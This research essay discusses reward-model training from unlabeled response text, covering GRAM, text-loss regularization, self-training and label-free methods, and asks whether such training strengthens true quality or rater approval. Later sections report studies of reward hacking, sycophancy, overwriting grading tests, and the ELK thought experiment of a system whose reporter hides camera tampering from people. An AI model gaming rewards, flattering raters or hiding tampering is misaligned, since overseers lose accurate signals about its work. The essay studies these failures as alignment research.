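Pairs from other domains appear to add 10.9 points, and using summarization pairs instead adds another 7.3. But the vanilla model may have received less training on the labels. According to the appendix, baseline reward models train for one pass over their data, while GRAM trains for two when adapting to a new task. With batches of 256 comparisons, that would be about 20 updates for the vanilla model and 40 for the others. The paper also doesn't specify whether the vanilla model used label smoothing. The vanilla model's score is close to the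 50 percent expected from guessing, so the 10.9 points could partly reflect a baseline that had barely started to learn.

The 7.3 points are better evidence, because the three pretrained versions used the same procedure and number of pairs. The summarization pairs came from the dataset that supplied the labels, so this pretraining is closer to Curated-TAPT than to DAPT. That dataset's full training set has 92,000 comparisons, fewer than the 100,000 unlabeled pairs, so some test posts may have been among the unlabeled text. Dubey's results suggest that this exposure makes little difference, at least in small experiments.

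In the 2020 experiments, DAPT on the wrong domain gained almost nothing on average. Here, even the pairs from other domains consisted of a prompt and two responses, so the model could have learned the layout of the task from them.

The developers also report that GRAM reached 75.6 percent with only 3,000 summarization labels, compared with 77.8 percent for a model trained on all 92,000. The model given 3,000 labels had already trained on general preference labels, which include summarization comparisons, so it may have seen more than 3,000 relevant labels.

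### A text loss during preference training

A reward model can also learn from response text and preferences at the same time. According to *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that adding a text-prediction loss on preferred responses helped reward models transfer to other data.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, developed this idea further. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, so early training can distort what the language model already represents. They kept the word-predicting layer next to the scoring layer and trained both with

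$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the text loss. In their most reliable version, the text loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big),$$

which falls as the model gives the preferred response $y_c$ a higher probability. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds. Unlike generative fine-tuning, this loss uses the labels, because it leaves out the rejected response.

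A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on either 400,000 or 40,000 labeled comparisons from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Labels | Text loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | No | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Yes | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
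| 40,000 | No | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Yes | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The text loss helped more on all three tests when labels were scarcer. With only 40,000 of the 400,000 labels, the model that used it also beat the ordinary model trained on all of them on both outside datasets. Two other versions that contrasted the preferred and rejected responses in the text loss did worse with 40,000 labels.

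*GRAM* includes this method as a baseline. The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1 to 77.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 72.8 to 71.2 percent for the smaller Llama model.

Yang and colleagues also tested training on wrong labels. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality, used them to label 20,000 comparisons, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then trained new reward models on these labels and used each one to pick the best of up to 405 responses per prompt. With many of the other methods, as the number of responses grew, the chosen responses scored higher on the new reward model but lower on the larger one. The model trained with the text loss kept most of its gain on the larger model's score.

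Flipping a label also makes the text loss train on the worse response, so a quarter of its targets were wrong. The text loss still helped, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from preserving the model's representations rather than from imitating good answers. Training the text loss on both responses would test this directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random flips may not resemble real labeling errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about raters with a consistent bias.

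### Pseudo-labels and written reasons

Self-training instead has a reward model guess which response in each unlabeled pair is better. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, kept only guesses with at least 80 percent confidence and repeated the process for three rounds. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Share of labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
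|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 1/16 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma, 2B | 1/4 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |

For the Llama model, pseudo-labels closed 88 percent of the gap between training on a small share of the labels and training on all of them. He and colleagues chose that small share partly because the model had little room to improve when trained on a quarter of the labels, so the gain applies to a favorable case. Self-training also gave the model more updates, and they didn't try text prediction on the same pairs, which would have shown whether the pseudo-labels were necessary.

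Self-training did not reverse the Gemma model's decline on Chat Hard, the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. The model scored 50.0 percent before any preference training, 36.0 percent after training on a quarter of the labels and 35.7 percent after self-training. He et al. attribute the decline to length, because the other chat questions favor longer answers and Chat Hard favors simpler ones. Training on all the labels gave only 37.5 percent, so pseudo-labels weren't the original cause. The larger Llama model improved from 40.8 to 59.2 percent with self-training.

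Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, added written reasons to the guesses. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a 14-billion-parameter model to explain a given preference, using 40,500 comparisons with human-written feedback.
2. Have it write reasons for 1 million labeled comparisons that lack them, and train a reward model to produce a reason and then a preference.
3. Let the reward model label 500,000 new pairs by majority vote over several attempts, discarding uncertain labels. Have the first model explain the remaining ones, then retrain the reward model on everything. Do this three times.
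4. Fine-tune the reward model on the comparisons with human-written feedback.

The explaining model writes several reasons for each label. A scoring rule favors reasons that are likely for that comparison but unlikely on their own, which removes generic praise. But the model always receives the label first, so it can write a convincing reason for a wrong label.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad responses, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for an ordinary generative model trained on the same labeled comparisons. The 6.5-point gain combines the effects of written reasons, human feedback and unlabeled pairs. In a test with different amounts of data, the largest improvements came within the first 1.5 million comparisons, which probably included all the labeled ones. The unlabeled pairs may therefore account for only a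 small part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply self-training to reward models, but He and colleagues had done so in 2024. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, also pretrained a reward model on unlabeled data. Their model needs a reference response for each prompt, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

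The main alternative is to collect far more labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on 26 million curated comparisons, 65 times as many as GRAM used in its main experiment.

### Preferences made without raters

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without any preference labels. They split web documents into a beginning and an ending, then trained the models to prefer a document's real ending to endings from other documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text gave steady gains on RewardBench and its successor across several kinds of model.

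A real ending differs from a mismatched one mainly in relevance, and two equally relevant answers can still differ in quality. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, describe what such training rewards in general. If a model could assign any score to any response, the best score would be

$$s^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the response among the preferred examples, $q$ is its probability among the rejected ones, and $C$ is a constant. Any feature that is more common among the preferred examples therefore raises the score, whether or not it makes a response better.

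In experiments with image captions, reward models that learned to reject captions from other images reached 99 percent accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the original model, because they relied more on length and style. Another reward model, which learned to prefer human captions to a model's captions, scored 36 percent on the benchmark, below chance, and favored captions that mentioned objects missing from the image. Creating the rejected caption by changing a single fact in the preferred one worked much better, because the two captions then had the same author and nearly the same wording.

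### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-n selection

Benchmark accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model agrees with the benchmark's label. GRAM's gain on RewardBench is good evidence that its preferences generalize to new prompts. But we can't tell from accuracy which features the model used. For example, *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that knowing which two systems made the videos is enough to predict 74 to 78 percent of the labels in video preference benchmarks.

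RM-Bench limits one such shortcut. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a format in which each prompt has three good and three bad responses in controlled styles, giving nine comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter version of GRAM scored 69.9 percent on RM-Bench overall and 55.2 percent on its mathematics questions. The version that scored 85.1 on RewardBench used a different base model, so the lower score on RM-Bench can't be attributed to style alone.

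Best-of-$n$ selection is a harder test of a reward model than accuracy on random pairs. The reward model scores $n$ responses to a prompt, and researchers check the quality of the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1 percent of responses have a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the mistake barely affects pairwise accuracy. But a set of 100 responses has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flawed response, and the reward model will then pick a flawed one.

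The result also depends on the judge that scores the selected response. In the GRAM experiments, the judge was another reward model, trained on separate preference data. When responses were selected from more than about 50 candidates, the judge's scores began to fall for the baselines' selections but not for GRAM's. This shows that GRAM is less prone to errors the judge can detect. But if GRAM and the judge both overrate confident answers, those answers would score too high in this test.

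They also used GRAM to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the assistant won 12.6 percent of comparisons against a reference system, while one trained with the label-smoothing baseline won 8.8 percent. The lead was similar after correcting for length (11.1 to 7.9 percent), so longer answers don't explain it, but GPT-4 may have other biases.

Wang and colleagues instead checked the selected answers against known solutions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. GRAM-R2 still selected well as the number of responses grew, while some other reward models got worse. These checks are stronger evidence about quality because correctness doesn't depend on a rater's taste, though they cover only questions whose answers can be checked.

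A reward model can also become more useful while its benchmark accuracy falls. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a model trained without labels was worse than the best supervised models at locating errors in reasoning, but was competitive at selecting answers and guiding reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two reward models with similar benchmark scores differed by 6.4 points at judging whether captions described things that weren't there. Retraining a reward model on automatically checked errors then reduced such mistakes in the selected captions by 5.1 points, but lowered the model's score on every reward benchmark.

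## Whether the text strengthens true quality or rater approval

A reward model can agree with raters more often because it has become better at recognizing either good responses or what raters like. Training on response text could cause either change. The text-prediction loss strengthens whatever features help predict the text, and responses in preference data may differ more in tone, length and flattery than in correctness. This is only a concern, since Burns and colleagues don't report how the responses in their data differed.

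The two responses about boiling an egg may differ in correctness at only one number, "eight" or "40". If one is also flattering, the flattery can run through the whole text, from "What a great question!" to a cheerful closing line. Representing tone can then help a model predict dozens of tokens slightly better, while representing correctness may help with only a few.

The 2023 result for generative fine-tuning can't show whether the student became better at judging quality or at predicting the labelers' tastes. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy against the labelers' choices, and that accuracy would rise in either case.

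### A two-feature example

The following example is invented, but it shows how much depends on which feature the text stage strengthens. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $a$ its appeal to raters for other reasons, such as flattery. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1. The weak supervisor scores each response as

$$y=0.8q+0.6a.$$

The student doesn't see $q$ and $a$ directly. It sees $s_q q$ and $s_a a$, where the scales $s_q$ and $s_a$ stand for the salience of each feature. It learns by ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalizing large weights. With a penalty of 1, it minimizes

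$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_q s_q q-w_a s_a a)^2\big]+w_q^2+w_a^2,$$

and its output is

$$\hat y=\frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2+1}\,0.8q+\frac{s_a^2}{s_a^2+1}\,0.6a.$$

A feature at scale 1 therefore has half as much influence on the student as on the labels, and a feature at scale 2 has four fifths as much. A feature with a large scale needs only a small weight, so the penalty suppresses it less.

| Feature whose scale doubles | Student's output | Correlation with quality | Correlation with the weak labels |
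|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.40q+0.30a$ | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Quality | $0.64q+0.30a$ | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Approval | $0.40q+0.48a$ | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Both | $0.64q+0.48a$ | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The weak labels have a correlation of 0.80 with quality. Doubling the scale of quality makes the student better than its supervisor, and doubling the scale of approval makes it worse. Doubling both changes nothing, so a text stage that makes every feature of the responses more salient by the same factor wouldn't help here.

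The last column shows why this is hard to detect. If the test labels come from raters with the same tastes as the supervisor, the better student scores slightly lower than the worse one.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty, which stands in for limited training. With a penalty of 0.01, all four students correlate at about 0.80 with quality, because they fit the labels almost exactly. With a penalty of 100, the correlation is 0.98 after doubling the scale of quality and 0.32 after doubling the scale of approval. In ridge regression, a fixed total penalty matters less as labels accumulate, so the choice of text helps or hurts most when labels are scarce.

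(In Yao and colleagues' model, the alignment $\rho$ plays a similar role, since a text stage could turn the dominant direction toward the true concept or away from it.)

### Predicting what the rater would think

Besides flattering the rater, a model could also win approval by learning to predict the rater's opinion in general, including the rater's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with an imaginary vault that an AI system guards.

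The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted video looks best. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief takes it. To predict that video accurately, the system must represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on people's answers about simple situations and hope it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

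Two different reporters could fit these training answers:

- The direct translator looks up what the system has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

If the people make no mistakes in training, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If the people make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Only the translator reveals tampering that is good enough to fool a person.

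The same choice arises for a reward model when raters make systematic mistakes, such as misreading sarcasm. A model that predicts the raters' beliefs can fit every label, including the mistaken ones that a model judging quality wouldn't fit. Limited training can still produce a model that judges quality if quality is much easier to learn than the raters' beliefs. Continued pretraining on domain text would reduce that advantage if it made the raters' beliefs easier to predict.

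In this theoretical argument, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, look for training methods that work even in the worst case. A plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method by that standard, and they don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

Burns and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiments, calling it "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text. They could easily imitate a human supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. The strong students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of the small language models that supervised them, so imitating those supervisors may have been unusually hard.

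Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to fit those mistakes. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They conclude that their setup may overstate how well a model would generalize from human supervision.

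This limits what we can conclude from the success of generative fine-tuning. Training on response text is unlikely to teach a model to represent the particular errors of a small reward model. It is more likely to teach the model to represent what people find convincing, since people wrote some of the responses and models trained to please them may have written the rest. The text stage could therefore help a student resist a small model's mistakes and still make it more likely to copy a person's.

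### Direct evidence from documents about behavior

A direct test would measure quality and approval separately in the same reward model, before and after it trains on ordinary responses. Neither Burns and colleagues nor the GRAM paper reports this. The closest experiment used text that describes an undesirable behavior rather than responses that display it.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether such text changes what a model does. They describe their results, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, as preliminary. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the request, such as writing a product review that hides the product's faults. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described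 a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.

They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, and used another model to classify the responses.

| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents saying Claude does it | After documents saying it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
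| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two sets used reward-hacking terms about equally often, so the claims in the documents probably matter more than the vocabulary. The first set was larger, at 150 million tokens to 92 million, but most of the change came within the first 59 million. Results were less consistent in the other models. The first set didn't increase reward hacking in model L, and the second didn't reduce it in model S, which often failed to stay on task.

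The effect extended to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers. They then tested the models with prompts in which users described their political views and asked the model to choose between two political statements. The model trained on the first set of documents matched the user's politics more often than the original model did, and the model trained on the second set matched them less often. Text about the pursuit of reward had changed how much a model deferred to the user, although the documents didn't demonstrate deference.

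More realistic training afterward removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded a program, already rare at 0.09 percent, fell to about zero. Deception returned to its usual level in all but one version, where it stayed slightly higher. Some differences in sycophancy remained after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but there was no significant difference after supervised training on the kind of examples Anthropic uses for its products.

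A further experiment suggests that supervised training can hide such effects. It had reduced reward-seeking reasoning to a low level in every model. Hu and colleagues then rewarded the models for both honest and cheating solutions. All the models cheated more, but those earlier trained on text describing Claude as a cheater reasoned about maximizing reward much more often than the others.

These results make it plausible that a text-prediction stage can strengthen or weaken approval-seeking, depending on the text. They are weak evidence about generative fine-tuning because a flattering response demonstrates flattery without stating that models flatter people, and because the experiment measured how assistants act, not how reward models score responses. The documents also repeated a few claims over tens of millions of tokens, which is probably much more concentrated than ordinary preference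 data.

### Indirect evidence from distracting features

Researchers have separately studied which feature a method finds when it has no labels for the task. Their work shows what can happen when rater approval is more prominent than truth, though it doesn't involve continued pretraining.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to find a model's knowledge from its activations alone. It turns each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and trains a linear probe $p$ to minimize

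$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out giving both a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can bring this loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter "k". Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. If $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$, the first term is $[h-h]^2=0$, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this on language models.

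In one test, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about IMDb reviews and applied three unsupervised methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The methods identified the reviews' sentiment well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, when the words were added. Two of the methods and many of the CCS probes mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

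Their next test is closer to rater approval. They described Alice as an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, then stated her opinion of each review as positive or negative at random. All three methods now identified Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a plot of the activations, positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups within each of Alice's opinions, so the model had kept its information about the reviews, but the opinion was more prominent. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce as clear an effect.

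Implicit opinions had a weaker effect. When Farquhar and colleagues described Alice's general attitude toward companies but never stated her answers, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on texts about companies. On other topics, the probes mostly remained accurate.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from true labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and then judged harder statements. For each math problem, the methods had to identify which of two solutions was correct. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution chosen at random, so the feature gave no information about which solution was correct.

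| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Over 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Up to about 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Up to about 2 points |

Prompting for the right feature often didn't help. One dataset contained public statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly all the methods' predictions still matched its political leaning better than its truth. Ensembles built from one kind of probe were the exception.

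Canavan and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they infer this salience from the same losses. Probes trained on few labels would give an independent measure of each feature's salience.

These studies also leave out task labels, which a reward model always has. In the two-feature example, the weak labels favor quality over approval, which limits how far approval can dominate. An unsupervised method has no such guidance. Canavan and colleagues tested no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the size of their losses doesn't carry over to the student models of Burns and colleagues.

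### Evidence that truth can stand out

Quality also affects text, and sometimes in many places. A wrong number early in a solution changes every number that depends on it. In a long conversation, a user whose program still fails will probably write back to complain, so a model that notices the error can better predict the user's next message. (The same user might also thank the assistant warmly for a wrong answer, in which case approval would be the better predictor.)

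Some experiments without labels have found the truth even where many people would get it wrong. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset by searching for labels that fit together. For a set of labels $D$, their score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i})-I(D).$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled "true", and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time and corrects any contradictions. It usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

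The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

| Task | Labels from the search | Reference labels | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing true answers where misconceptions are common | 90.9 | 92.0 | The benchmark |
| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | The authors' own statements |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | One human rater per comparison |

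The first two tasks separate truth from human opinion. A model that predicted what people commonly believe should do poorly on the misconceptions, and human annotators were only 60 percent accurate at guessing the authors' gender. On both tasks, the most coherent labels the search could find were close to the facts. This is encouraging, but familiar misconceptions are an easy case because so much text corrects them. The search also did not have to overcome mistaken labels, which favor a model that simulates human judgment.

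The third result is weaker evidence about quality, because the test labels were the majority vote of four human raters. The search may have produced labels closer to that vote simply because one rater's labels are noisier than the combined labels of four.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model without human labels for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model was trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. A third reward model scored both assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code, where correctness is easier to check. The human labels may have been especially good for math and code. The higher chat scores could reflect either better answers or answers that fit the scoring model's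 biases.

The score $U(D)$ has no term for quality either. Labels that always favored the longer response could score well, because they would be easy to predict from one another and would contain no contradictions. The method succeeds when the concept the researchers want is also the most natural one for the model. To show this limit, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method picked the better poem no more accurately than chance.

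The main reason to hope that training on response text strengthens true quality is that gains have appeared outside the training data, as with GRAM on RewardBench. Learning a taste specific to one group of raters would probably not help there, though learning a taste that most raters share still could.

### A test with conflicting responses

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, researchers would write a correct and a wrong response in both a neutral and a flattering tone, keeping all four the same length. They would check the answers again after changing the tone. They would also need to confirm that raters prefer the flattering version when both answers are correct. Otherwise, the experiment would measure tone rather than approval.

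The next step is to continue pretraining copies of one model, each on a different selection of these responses, with the same number of tokens and updates.

| Text for continued pretraining | Feature that varies | Expected effect if prediction strengthens what varies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers, all neutral | Quality | Quality becomes easier to read out |
| Correct answers, half of them flattering | Approval | Approval becomes easier to read out |
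| All four kinds in equal numbers | Both, independently | The more predictive feature gains more |
| Correct, neutral answers | Neither | Only general effects of training and layout |
| Ordinary preference data | Unknown | The result that matters in practice |

Before and after the text stage, the researchers would train linear probes for correctness and for flattery on new problems. Some probes would use as few as 20 labels, because these are the most sensitive to how prominent each feature is. Unsupervised methods would be useful because they tend to find the most prominent feature, which is also why they fail at finding knowledge. If the main direction of variation in the activations shifts from correctness to flattery, the text stage has made flattery more prominent.

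All the models would then train on the same weak labels, from a supervisor with a known weakness for flattery. The most informative test pairs set a correct, neutral response against a wrong, flattering one. The two-feature example shows why, if we take pairs of responses at random and assume that both features follow a normal distribution:

| Feature whose scale doubles | Picks the better response, all pairs | Picks the better response, pairs in conflict |
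|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 59% |
| Quality | 86% | 72% |
| Approval | 72% | 44% |

Half of all random pairs involve no conflict, and every student gets those right, so differences between students are twice as large on conflicting pairs as on random pairs. With 400 conflicting pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The experiment would also need several runs per text set. A second set of pairs, in which both answers are equally correct but only one is flattering, would measure the preference for flattery by itself. A reward model without that preference would choose the flattering answer about half the time.

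One version of the experiment should use a small model as the supervisor, and another should use people. The people could be raters with too little time to check the arithmetic, whose mistakes the researchers can identify. If the text stage helps the student resist the small model's errors but not the raters', imitation saliency would be a likely explanation. Burns and colleagues propose a similar check, in which children aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

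They also leave open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable when an assistant trains against it. One could test this on the same problems by having each reward model choose the best of 1, 10 or 100 responses. If the text stage has strengthened true quality, the share of correct answers should keep rising with the number of candidates. If it has strengthened rater approval, the chosen answers should become more flattering and may eventually be correct less often.
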